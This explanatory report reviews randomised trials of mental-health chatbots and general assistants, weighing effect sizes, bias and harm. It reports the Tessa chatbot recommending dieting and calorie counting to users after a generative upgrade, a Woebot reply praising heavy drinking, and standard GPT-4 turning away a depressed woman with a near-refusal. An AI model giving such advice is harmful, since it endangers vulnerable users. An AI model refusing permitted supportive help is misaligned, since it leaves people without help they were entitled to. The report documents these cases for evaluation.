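Simon and colleagues suggest that some patients were disappointed by such limited help and became more discouraged, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that risk was highest among patients who started a programme and stopped within three months, and lowest among those who actively declined it, which offers some support for this explanation.

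This evidence is weaker than the main result because nobody randomly assigned patients to stop early. People may give up on a course because they are in crisis. The same pattern appeared with care management, which had no clear overall increase in self-harm, possibly because patients stayed in it longer. The Mental Elf puts engagement beyond nine months at 17% for care management and 2% for the skills course, so fewer care management patients may have had a short and discouraging experience.

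Simon also blames the lack of real-time feedback. The team could not tell how patients were reacting to the messages and may have kept sending them to people who found them unhelpful. The Mental Elf suggests that the four skills may work less well outside a full course of DBT. That could explain why the course did not help, but it is a less convincing explanation for an increase in self-harm.

Chance may also have exaggerated the 29% increase. If the course harmed only the 39% who took part, their risk would have had to rise by about 2 percentage points, from a base of about 3%, to produce the difference between the groups. That is a large rise for a few videos and messages to cause. Alternatively, the invitation itself may have upset some patients who never took part.

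The researchers wrote that these low-intensity programmes had no benefit over usual care in these health systems, but that this does not argue against identifying and treating suicide risk. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the delivery of the programmes may have failed, rather than the therapies they were based on. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) adds that all the patients had access to specialist care, so results could differ for people without it.

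In another trial, reported by Psychiatric News (2023), adolescents diagnosed with non-suicidal self-injury were less likely to harm themselves after online emotion regulation therapy than with usual care. Online delivery alone therefore probably does not explain the harm that Simon and colleagues found. The two trials do not contradict each other, because their patients and treatments were different.

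### What the result means for assistants

A general assistant can teach paced breathing or mindfulness in a few sentences, so its content may overlap with the skills course. But its users start the conversation themselves, whereas patients in the trial received an offer they had not asked for. The assistant can also adapt when a user says an exercise is useless, which gives it some of the feedback that Simon considered essential. However, it may misjudge the reply, and usually no clinician is following the case.

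These differences are too large for the hazard ratio of 1.29 to apply to assistants. But the trial shows that brief, well-meant help can't be assumed to be harmless. For users with frequent suicidal thoughts, a forecast should allow for an increase in self-harm as well as a reduction. The range of 5% to 11% for ordinary deterioration does not cover such an increase.

Direct evidence would require a very large trial. Detecting a rise from 3.10% to 3.92% would take about 8,200 people per group, by the approximate formula used earlier for rare harms. The total of about 16,400 is nearly four times the number Torok and colleagues pooled from 16 comparisons. Reports of deaths allegedly linked to assistants can't replace such a trial, because they have no comparison group.

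### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

Trials can also mislead when the product changes afterwards. Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. It delivered Body Positive, a programme of eight ten-minute conversations condensed from an online CBT course. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* describes it as effective in reducing concerns about weight and shape among at-risk US women with an average age of 21.

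*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based chatbot that its developers intended for women at risk of an eating disorder, not as a treatment for people who already had one.

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered the chatbot Tessa to the public through its website. The charity withdrew Tessa in May 2023 after users reported that the chatbot had recommended dieting and counting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had by then added generative AI, so the chatbot could give advice that was not in the script the researchers had tested.

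A script does not guarantee suitable replies either. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. The article treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and notes that it included a "proprietary AI algorithm". The algorithm is a fair reason to doubt that Tessa was rule-based, but the reply is not, because a rule-based program can also match a message to the wrong line in its script.

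Before a trial, researchers can read every line of a chatbot's script and look for user messages that trigger the wrong line. They cannot read every reply a generative system might produce, so they have to test a sample and accept that they will miss some bad replies.

The trial of Tessa tested the version from before the upgrade. Some of the benefit might have remained if users still received the same eight conversations. The safety record was less likely to carry over, because a single new kind of reply could harm people without changing the average result. People who already had an eating disorder may also have been more common among the charity's users than in the trial, and the new replies were more dangerous for them.

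This problem is harder with general assistants because companies often replace the underlying models, sometimes before researchers can run and publish one trial, and can change an assistant's instructions or memory without changing the model's name. A trial of an assistant running GPT-4o is direct evidence about that model with the settings used in the trial, but only indirect evidence about its successors. Before applying the result to a newer version, researchers could at least give both versions the same difficult messages, including some from people with eating disorders, and ask clinicians to compare the replies.

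## Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Tessa became harder to predict once its operator added generative AI to a scripted program. Researchers have tested both scripted and generative chatbots in randomised trials. On average, scripted chatbots reduce depression about as much as unguided courses do, and their effect on anxiety is small at best. Two generative chatbots, Therabot and Kai, did well compared with waiting lists, but both had features that general assistants lack.

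### How a chatbot produces a reply

A scripted chatbot sorts each message into a category, by matching keywords or using a trained classifier, and sends the reply its developers wrote for that category. If a user writes that a manager humiliated them in a meeting and that they feel worthless, the chatbot might classify the message as a problem at work and invite them to write down the thought that they are worthless and look for evidence against it. A trained classifier is a form of machine learning, so a product can be "AI-based" and still reply only from a script.

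A generative chatbot composes each reply instead of looking up a stored one. Its language model uses the developers' instructions and the conversation so far to calculate how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers can influence the reply through training, instructions and filters, but they don't know in advance what it will be.

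The company behind Woebot compared the two approaches in a two-week trial with 160 adults (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). In the generative version, software checked each user message for signs of risk and changes of subject before the language model could answer, then checked the model's reply against formatting rules and a list of banned words.

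After the trial, the researchers read all 2,207 generated replies. None gave a diagnosis or medical advice, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 740, or higher if failures cluster in a few people's conversations. In one reply that passed the checks, the chatbot told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

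Users confirmed that the generative version had described their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Yet satisfaction was similar in both groups. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 34% in the scripted group, so if they had only two answers to choose from, about two thirds of each group believed they had the generative one. The trial did not compare symptoms, so it can't show whether being understood more accurately makes people feel better.

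### Woebot's first trial

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a trial of 70 people aged 18 to 28, recruited through a university social media site. The researchers randomly assigned 34 of them to use the chatbot Woebot for up to 20 sessions over two weeks and directed the others to a self-help e-book. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect size of 0.44 in Woebot's favor for depression and no significant difference for anxiety.

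An e-book is a tougher comparison than a waiting list, but the trial was small and short, and participants knew which group they were in. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the confidence interval around the effect size of 0.44 at about 0 to 0.9. Later trials also found a benefit for depression and little or none for anxiety.

### What the pooled trials show

Three recent meta-analyses cover this field. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, separated scripted chatbots from those built on large language models. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. Gong and colleagues included 29 trials and also covered dropout.

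| Meta-analysis | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues, generative | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

The estimates for depression are closer than they look. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group changed from the start, and they appear to have divided the difference by the standard deviation of those changes. People's scores before and after treatment are correlated, so changes vary less than the scores themselves, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger effect. Where trials did not report the correlation for depression, the researchers assumed it was 0.85. If that held throughout, their estimate on the usual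 scale would be:

0.55 × √(2 × (1 − 0.85)) ≈ 0.30

Yuan and colleagues' overall estimate of 0.40 depends heavily on small trials. The researchers report effects of 0.25 for scripted chatbots and 0.27 for generative ones. These two groups cover all ten trials, so the overall effect can be 0.40 only if the researchers weighted the trials differently in the two calculations. A random-effects model gives small trials nearly as much weight as large ones when results differ between trials. If each trial is weighted by its precision, the overall effect is about 0.26.

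In the largest trial, with 487 people in Malawi, the effect was only 0.07. Yuan and colleagues also found that benefits tended to be larger in smaller trials, a possible sign of publication bias.

A fair estimate of the effect of scripted chatbots is 0.25 to 0.30, which matches the 0.27 that Karyotaki and colleagues found for unguided iCBT. Delivering the lessons by chat does not seem to make them much more effective. The benefit also fades. In the review by Gong and colleagues, the effect on depression fell from 0.55 after treatment to 0.32 at follow-up.

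None of the three reviews shows that generative chatbots work better or worse than scripted ones. Du and colleagues' estimate of 0.41 comes from three studies, and its interval runs from serious harm to a very large benefit. Yuan and colleagues pooled ten trials, but only two tested generative chatbots, and neither of those tested Therabot or Kai.

### Control conditions, length and anxiety

Yuan and colleagues found an effect of 0.53 when the comparison group got a book, 0.19 when it was on a waiting list and 0.09 when it got conventional care. This is odd, because waiting lists usually make a programme look better. Other differences between the trials probably explain it. Four of the five trials with a book tested students or other young adults, while the Malawi trial used a waiting list. The other two reviews found no clear difference between types of control.

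The trials also don't reliably establish a best length of treatment. Du and colleagues suggest that four to eight weeks may be a critical period for scripted chatbots, but the number of days made no significant difference in their own analysis. The largest effect in the review by Yuan and colleagues, 0.95, came from a single 16-week trial with 63 students.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that they may have detected no effect on anxiety because only one of the ten chatbots included exposure. In exposure, a central treatment for many anxiety problems, people gradually face what they fear. This explanation is more convincing than their other one, that eight trials may have been too few to detect an effect. The number of trials explains little, because their confidence interval excludes an effect much larger than 0.15. Gong and colleagues did find a small benefit for anxiety, perhaps because they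 excluded trials of people who had no symptoms at the start.

Many of these trials tested student volunteers, but *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a British trial that offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for NHS talking therapy. On average, depression scores changed by nearly the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). Of 625 patients invited, only 76 entered the trial and 30 of those were lost to follow-up, so a difference of about 3 points in either direction remains possible. Still, like REEACT, the trial found no sign that adding a digital programme helps patients in a health service.

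### Therabot

The strongest result for a generative chatbot comes from Dartmouth College, where the researchers built the chatbot they tested, Therabot. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours developing it. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the team wrote its own training set based on good practice in psychotherapy and CBT. If someone says they feel nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest stepping back to ask why they feel that way.

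*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through a national Meta ad campaign, then gave 106 of them unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

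After four weeks, average PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The Therabot group still had lower scores at eight weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also improved more with Therabot. The eating disorder result concerns prevention, because these participants did not have an established disorder, according to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*.

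Dartmouth's announcement reports improvements of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. These percentages are for the Therabot group only. Depression scores also fell in the waiting-list group, by more than two fifths as much.

The 3.5-point advantage is an effect of about 0.7 if the standard deviation is 5. It is close to the 3.3 points by which guided iCBT beat waiting lists in the 2021 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, and larger than the 2.5 points for unguided courses. A generative chatbot may therefore match a course with a human guide. But this was one trial with three kinds of patients, so the result for each condition comes from a fairly small group.

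Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and sent about 260 messages. That is more time than women in the Mexican app trial spent on Mindsurf in six months.

### Kai

Kai is a chatbot that runs in WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and several other therapies. It also prompts users each morning and evening, remembers earlier conversations and sends weekly progress summaries. It draws on a library of therapeutic material to generate replies, and clinicians review messages that the software flags as risky.

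Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of the chatbot Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. By the end, the Kai group had an advantage over the waiting list of 2.15 points on the GAD-7 anxiety scale (1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale (1.35 to 2.63), both effect sizes of roughly 0.4. Well-being also improved more with Kai than in the other two groups.

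A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), appears to cover 977 of the students from the same trial. It gives the average scores behind these differences.

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), start to 12 weeks | 7.2 to 6.3 | 7.5 to 8.7 | 7.5 to 8.7 |
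| Depression (PHQ-9), start to 12 weeks | 7.6 to 6.7 | 8.2 to 7.9 | 7.9 to 8.9 |
| Anxiety score fell below 10, among those who began at 10 or above | 57% | 10% | 7% |
| Depression score fell below 10, among those who began at 10 or above | 46% | 26% | 14% |

Anxiety fell by 0.9 points in the Kai group and rose by 1.2 in the waiting-list group, so less than half of Kai's advantage came from students getting better. Kai may have protected students from a bad few months more than it treated existing anxiety. That is a real benefit, but the advantage might be smaller in calmer times.

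Kai had no effect on post-traumatic symptoms, which fell slightly in all three groups. The students' average score on that questionnaire was only a little above normal for their age, so they had little room to improve. In the HCPLive interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the lead author adds that the product was not designed to treat trauma.

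### Why group therapy did not reduce anxiety

Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, even though students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. The trial took place during a prolonged period of stress in Israel, and Shoshani suggests that a weekly meeting may have been too little for some students, whereas Kai was available whenever anxiety rose.

The amount of time is unlikely to explain the result. Students spent about 82 minutes a week with Kai, or roughly 16 hours over the trial if that average covers all 12 weeks. Ten 90-minute group sessions come to 15 hours. But each therapy group had around 20 members and one psychologist, so an equal share of a session would have given each member about four and a half minutes to speak, whereas Kai always responded to each student individually.

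Availability at difficult moments can't fully explain Kai's results either, because scripted chatbots are also available at any hour and have had little or no effect on anxiety. Individual attention, Kai's frequent prompts or the content of the exercises may have mattered more.

This is weak evidence that a chatbot works better than therapy. The trial compared Kai with large therapy groups that had no detectable effect on anxiety, and Kai's advantage over them on depression was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Smaller groups or individual therapy would have been a harder test.

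About 91% of the students in the group sessions said the sessions were helpful, although the students' anxiety had risen on average. People who praise a general assistant may also be mistaken about its effect on their symptoms.

### Whether two points matter to a patient

A two-point difference on the PHQ-9 could mean that someone sleeps badly and feels tired on several days in a fortnight instead of on most days. Many people would notice that, but it would not make someone with moderate depression well. An average difference of two points can also include some people who improve a great deal and others who don't change.

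The results for students who started with at least moderate symptoms are more informative. Among them, 46% of those offered Kai fell below the depression threshold of 10, compared with 14% of those on the waiting list, or about one more student for every three offered Kai. Counting students who cross the threshold makes the benefit look bigger than the two-point difference does, partly because a drop from 10 to 9 counts as much as a drop from 20 to 5.

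Three months later, the difference on this measure was no longer significant for depression (51% with Kai and 37% on the waiting list), but it persisted for anxiety (51% and 14%). Only 64% of all students answered this follow-up survey. Their average scores on both questionnaires were still about two points better with Kai.

### The researchers' ties to the products

Shoshani is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes Kai. The trial was partly protected against bias because an assistant with no link to the company ran the random assignment and the analysts did not know which group was which. These steps don't protect against bias in earlier decisions, such as whether to compare Kai with groups of 20 or with individual therapy.

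The study's public registration is dated 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, although the second paper describes the trial as pre-registered. That paper also includes all 977 students in its 12-week results and does not report any method for handling missing scores. Complete data would be unusual, since about a fifth of people drop out of chatbot trials.

None of this shows that the result is wrong. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the researchers' modest conclusion that Kai's role is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool". But developers or company staff also took part in the trials of Woebot, Therabot and Flourish. Until independent teams repeat these trials, it remains possible that some of the reported benefit came from favourable choices about how to run them.

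### Flourish

Flourish is an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a mindful walk or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested it on 486 students at three US institutions in autumn 2024. They gave half the students the app for six weeks, asking them to use it at least two days a week, and put the rest on a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

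At six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, with an effect size of 0.33. They also had slightly better results for loneliness, belonging, resilience and mindfulness. But the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the main results would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

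The researchers had not selected students for distress, and the students used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week, which gave it little chance to help. Such an app might therefore still help people with depression, but the trial shows that a general benefit for mood can't be taken as evidence of a benefit for symptoms.

Flourish is technically the closest of these products to a general assistant. During the trial it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the kind of models people could use through ChatGPT. The company added dozens of prompts written by psychologists, a library of activities, daily reminders and a separate crisis service.

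### The bond with a chatbot

Psychotherapy researchers often ask patients about their working alliance with a therapist, which includes trust, a sense of being understood and agreement about the work. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a human therapist. Kai's users rated its warmth and competence about as highly as students rated those of the human group therapists.

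These ratings show that people can feel close to a program, but not that the program does what a therapist does. People may rate a chatbot generously because they expect less of it. The Therabot ratings were also compared with those of patients in other studies, who had different problems and expectations.

In the Kai trial, students who reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and improved more. Students who sent more messages also had larger falls in anxiety. The researchers did not randomly assign alliance or amount of use, so feeling better may have made students like Kai more and keep writing to it. The Mexican trial, which randomly extended access, found no added benefit from the extra use.

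People don't seem to need a generative system to form a strong bond with a chatbot, since the two versions of Woebot received similar bond ratings. Closeness is therefore one of the results most likely to hold for general assistants, which also reply to what people write and often remember past conversations. Whether that closeness helps users or makes them dependent is a separate question.

### What could hold for a general assistant

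Like the successful chatbots, general assistants are available at any hour and respond to each person's situation. If those features produced the benefits, assistants should do about as well. Scripted chatbots are also always available, but their results for anxiety were weak, which suggests that availability alone does not explain the benefits. Nobody has yet shown how much a better understanding of the user adds.

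The benefit for depression depends more clearly on the chatbots' design. Yuan and colleagues included only chatbots with CBT as a core component, and Kai and Therabot both steered people towards therapeutic techniques. A general assistant usually offers these techniques only if the user asks. Students' regular use of Kai also depended on prompts, and they got academic credit for taking part. Kai's staff could step in when a student was at risk.

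It is harder to judge how much Therabot's special training mattered. Newer general models might match its replies without 100,000 hours of specialist work, at least when someone asks for CBT. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to the same model with or without the therapeutic instructions, exercises and reminders.

The existing forecast compares assistants with usual care, so the waiting-list results need adjusting. In the iCBT trials, unguided courses had a 1.6-point smaller advantage over usual care than over waiting lists. If the same drop applied here, Therabot's advantage on depression would fall from 3.5 points to 1.9, and Kai's from 2.0 to 0.4. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points, these are standardized effects of about 0.35 and 0.07.

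This adjustment is rough, and the students who used Kai had milder symptoms and less room to improve. Even so, the better of the two results only reaches the top of the forecast range of 0.15 to 0.35. The results for purpose-built chatbots don't justify raising that range for an assistant that lacks those chatbots' exercises, prompts and staff.

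## Trials that gave people a general assistant for personal problems

Researchers have also run randomised trials of general assistants, or of the models behind them with brief instructions added. In two trials, depression scores improved more with ChatGPT than with no help, but both estimates are imprecise. In two others, a conversation about a personal problem had no lasting advantage over a different activity.

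### ChatGPT compared with no help

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. They assigned 60 to ChatGPT, 44 to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind and 43 to no intervention. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to the app about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week for three weeks. Most conversations ran on GPT-4o, and the rest on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

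Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.6), an effect size of 0.44. The effects on anxiety (0.27, −0.16 to 0.70) and well-being (0.20, −0.17 to 0.56) were not significant. The effect on a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life, was only 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50).

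The PHQ-9 result is fragile. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers tested four outcomes and had not registered this comparison in advance. A simple correction for four tests raises the figure to 8%, above the usual 5% threshold.

Final scores are also missing for 24 of the 60 people in the ChatGPT group and 15 of the 43 in the control group. The researchers estimated the effect by assuming that these people fared like similar people who answered. If the missing ChatGPT users got no benefit, the average advantage would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.5. People with a favourable view of AI were more likely to answer the final survey, so the results may leave out some people who were disappointed by ChatGPT.

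*Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, an August preprint by Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports a larger trial of 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. For 28 days, each participant either had access to ChatGPT, an educational e-book or Nancy, a chatbot that runs on a language model built for psychological counselling, or was on a waiting list.

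Nancy's users had PHQ-9 scores 2.13 points lower than ChatGPT's users (0.59 to 3.66) and 2.95 points lower than people on the waiting list (1.54 to 4.35). Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate for ChatGPT against the waiting list:

2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 points

The same subtraction works for the e-book and for anxiety.

| Group | Depression (PHQ-9), compared with waiting list | Anxiety (GAD-7), compared with waiting list |
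|---|---|---|
| Nancy | 2.95 points better | 1.90 points better |
| ChatGPT | 0.82 points better | 0.32 points better |
| E-book | 2.86 points worse | 1.45 points worse |

ChatGPT's advantage on depression has an effect size of about 0.17, less than half the effect Kuta and colleagues found. If the four groups were similar in size and spread, the confidence interval for this advantage would run from about −0.7 to 2.3 points, so the trial does not establish that ChatGPT did better than nothing.

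The e-book's readers finished almost 3 points worse than people who got nothing, a gap too large for chance to explain easily. This is odd because the self-help trials pooled by Tong and colleagues, which included books, showed an average benefit. The e-book may have made readers more aware of their symptoms, or disappointed people who had hoped for a chatbot. Uneven dropout could also have distorted the comparison.

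Whatever the cause, it is a reason for some caution about the trial's other results. It also means that if the e-book had been the only control, ChatGPT would have finished 3.7 points ahead, slightly more than Therabot's lead over a waiting list.

A true advantage of 1 to 2 points would fit both ChatGPT trials, which estimated 2.5 and 0.8 points. The control group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues got access to ChatMind afterwards, so both trials in effect used waiting lists as controls. The advantage over usual care is probably smaller.

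None of the trials provides good evidence that ChatGPT reduces anxiety, and Yuan and colleagues found no good evidence that CBT chatbots do. This does not seem to be a limit of chatbots in general, because Nancy reduced anxiety compared with the waiting list (by 0.56 to 3.24 points), as Therabot and Kai did in their trials.

### Advice compared with a chat about hobbies

The largest trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), gave a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the model's instructions between these groups, putting more or less emphasis on safety and on concrete steps, and including or leaving out personal information about the participant. A ninth group talked to the same model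 about hobbies or interests.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, so discussing a problem raised the figure by only 16 percentage points. Even among people who rated their problems as most severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. These are self-reports, and some people may have counted things they would have done anyway.

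Following the advice did not produce a lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group. Right after the conversation, the hobby group scored slightly higher on a combined measure of well-being, by 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.07). The paper's abstract attributes the early gap to a temporary fall in well-being caused by personal advice, but its discussion also attributes it to a brief lift from talking about hobbies.

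People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, even in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with personal problems. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

This trial compares discussing a problem with GPT-4o to having an ordinary chat with it, so it cannot show whether talking to an AI is better than doing nothing. If any friendly conversation with GPT-4o raised well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, both groups would gain 0.2 and the difference between them would be zero. The difference would also be zero if neither conversation had any effect, or if both lowered well-being slightly and by the same amount.

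Well-being was back near its starting level in all nine groups by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting effect unlikely. But scores can change for other reasons, such as the season or the news. A tenth group that filled in the questionnaires without talking to the model would have shown how large these changes were.

Giving the model personal information made a small difference. With it, 77.7% of people followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08). But people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group. The model had only survey answers, while a general assistant may have months of conversations to draw on, so personalisation could have a larger effect in ordinary use.

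### Relationship advice compared with a writing exercise

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a one-paragraph instruction to act as a relationship therapist, show empathy, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. Amanda is somewhere between a general assistant and a therapy chatbot, and a user could paste a similar paragraph into ChatGPT.

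All 258 participants were in a relationship and had a specific problem with it. Half talked to Amanda. The others described a recent disagreement with their partner, wrote about how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone might see it, and planned how to take that view over the next two weeks. Each task took 15 to 30 minutes.

Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction, communication and individual well-being. Right after the session, Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which their partner pressed for a discussion and they withdrew, which was their only advantage over the writing group. The advantage was no longer significant two weeks later, and with 14 measures it could easily be a false positive. With about 120 people per group at follow-up, the trial could have missed a true difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

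This trial also had no untreated group. Everyone joined with a current problem, and some disputes fade within two weeks without help. The researchers left people out of the results if they did not finish their task or could not get the chatbot to work.

The partners did not take part, and a user can feel that communication has improved even if their partner disagrees. An assistant also gets only one side of the dispute. Still, the comparison with writing is useful because a writing exercise is free and cannot give bad advice. If writing helps as much as a conversation with an assistant, much of the benefit may come from spending twenty minutes thinking about the problem from another angle.

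### Whether a therapeutic design makes a difference

The trials gave different results on whether a therapy chatbot works better than a general assistant. Nancy outperformed ChatGPT by 2.13 PHQ-9 points in the trial by Zhu and colleagues, while ChatMind outperformed it by only 0.2 in the smaller trial by Kuta and colleagues. But the confidence interval in the smaller trial runs from 2.2 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.6 in ChatMind's. Because this range includes Nancy's 2.13-point advantage, the smaller trial does not show that therapy chatbots and general assistants are equally good.

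The products also differ. ChatMind uses instructions and a set session structure to guide people from a problem to a small step they could take, an approach called solution-focused therapy. Nancy's underlying model is specialised for counselling. ChatMind was harder to start using because participants needed a promotional code, and 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. But low use doesn't obviously explain the result, because among people who completed the study as instructed, ChatGPT's users had slightly larger falls in depression.

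Nancy's therapeutic content may explain its advantage, although the trial did not test this separately. Greater warmth does not seem to be the reason. The average empathy rating was 35.5 among Nancy's users and 34.9 among ChatGPT's, a difference well within chance. The two groups also exchanged similar numbers of messages with their chatbots on the days they used them. As with the two versions of Woebot, users' ratings revealed little about how the chatbots differed.

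*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial that points towards empathy instead. In January 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to three groups of 20. One group talked for an hour to standard GPT-4, and another talked for an hour to GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, use simple language and avoid judgement or intrusive questions. The third went on a waiting list. The researchers measured symptoms with the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 42, where higher scores mean worse symptoms.

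| Group | Before | One week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.7 | 17.1 | −2.6 |
| Standard GPT-4 | 17.4 | 20.5 | +3.2 |
| Waiting list | 18.6 | 20.2 | +1.7 |

Scores rose by a statistically significant amount in the standard GPT-4 group, but they also rose in the waiting-list group. The two groups differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −2 to 5, so the trial does not show that standard GPT-4 was worse than being on the waiting list.

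The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is larger, at 5.8 points. Some of it may be due to chance differences in starting scores. The supportive group began with the highest average and the standard group with the lowest, and unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the middle. The gap in final scores alone is 3.5 points.

The chatbots' design also makes the result harder to apply to today's assistants. Neither could remember earlier messages in the conversation, so a woman who had spent half an hour explaining her situation got replies that took none of it into account. In the researchers' example, standard GPT-4 told a woman who felt depressed "I'm unable to provide the help that you need" and advised her to talk to someone else. The supportive version also recommended professional help, but offered to keep listening. If that example is typical, the trial compared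 a supportive conversation with something close to a refusal.

This may explain why instructions made so much less difference in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where more emphasis on safety or concrete steps had no effect on well-being. GPT-4o discussed the person's problem in all eight groups of that trial. Instructions may matter much more when a model would otherwise turn people away than when it already engages with them. The pilot had only 20 women in each group, so its result is also more likely to be a fluke.

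### Worsening symptoms and harmful replies

The forecast from the programme trials was that 5% to 11% of users would deteriorate. Luettgau and colleagues provide the closest check. They used the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, which are the first two questions of the longer questionnaires, each scored from 0 to 6 in total. At follow-up, about 6% to 8% of people in each group had worsened by at least 2 points, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

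That is within the forecast range, but it is a weak test of the forecast. One symptom going from absent to present on more than half of days is enough for a 2-point rise, whereas the programme trials counted people as worse only if their PHQ-9 score rose by about 6 points. Every group also talked to GPT-4o, so we don't know how many people would have worsened without it.

The comparison between groups is also imprecise. If the nine groups were about equal in size, the hobby group had roughly 256 people, of whom about 18 (7%) got worse. The trial could easily have missed a rate of 10% among people who discussed a problem.

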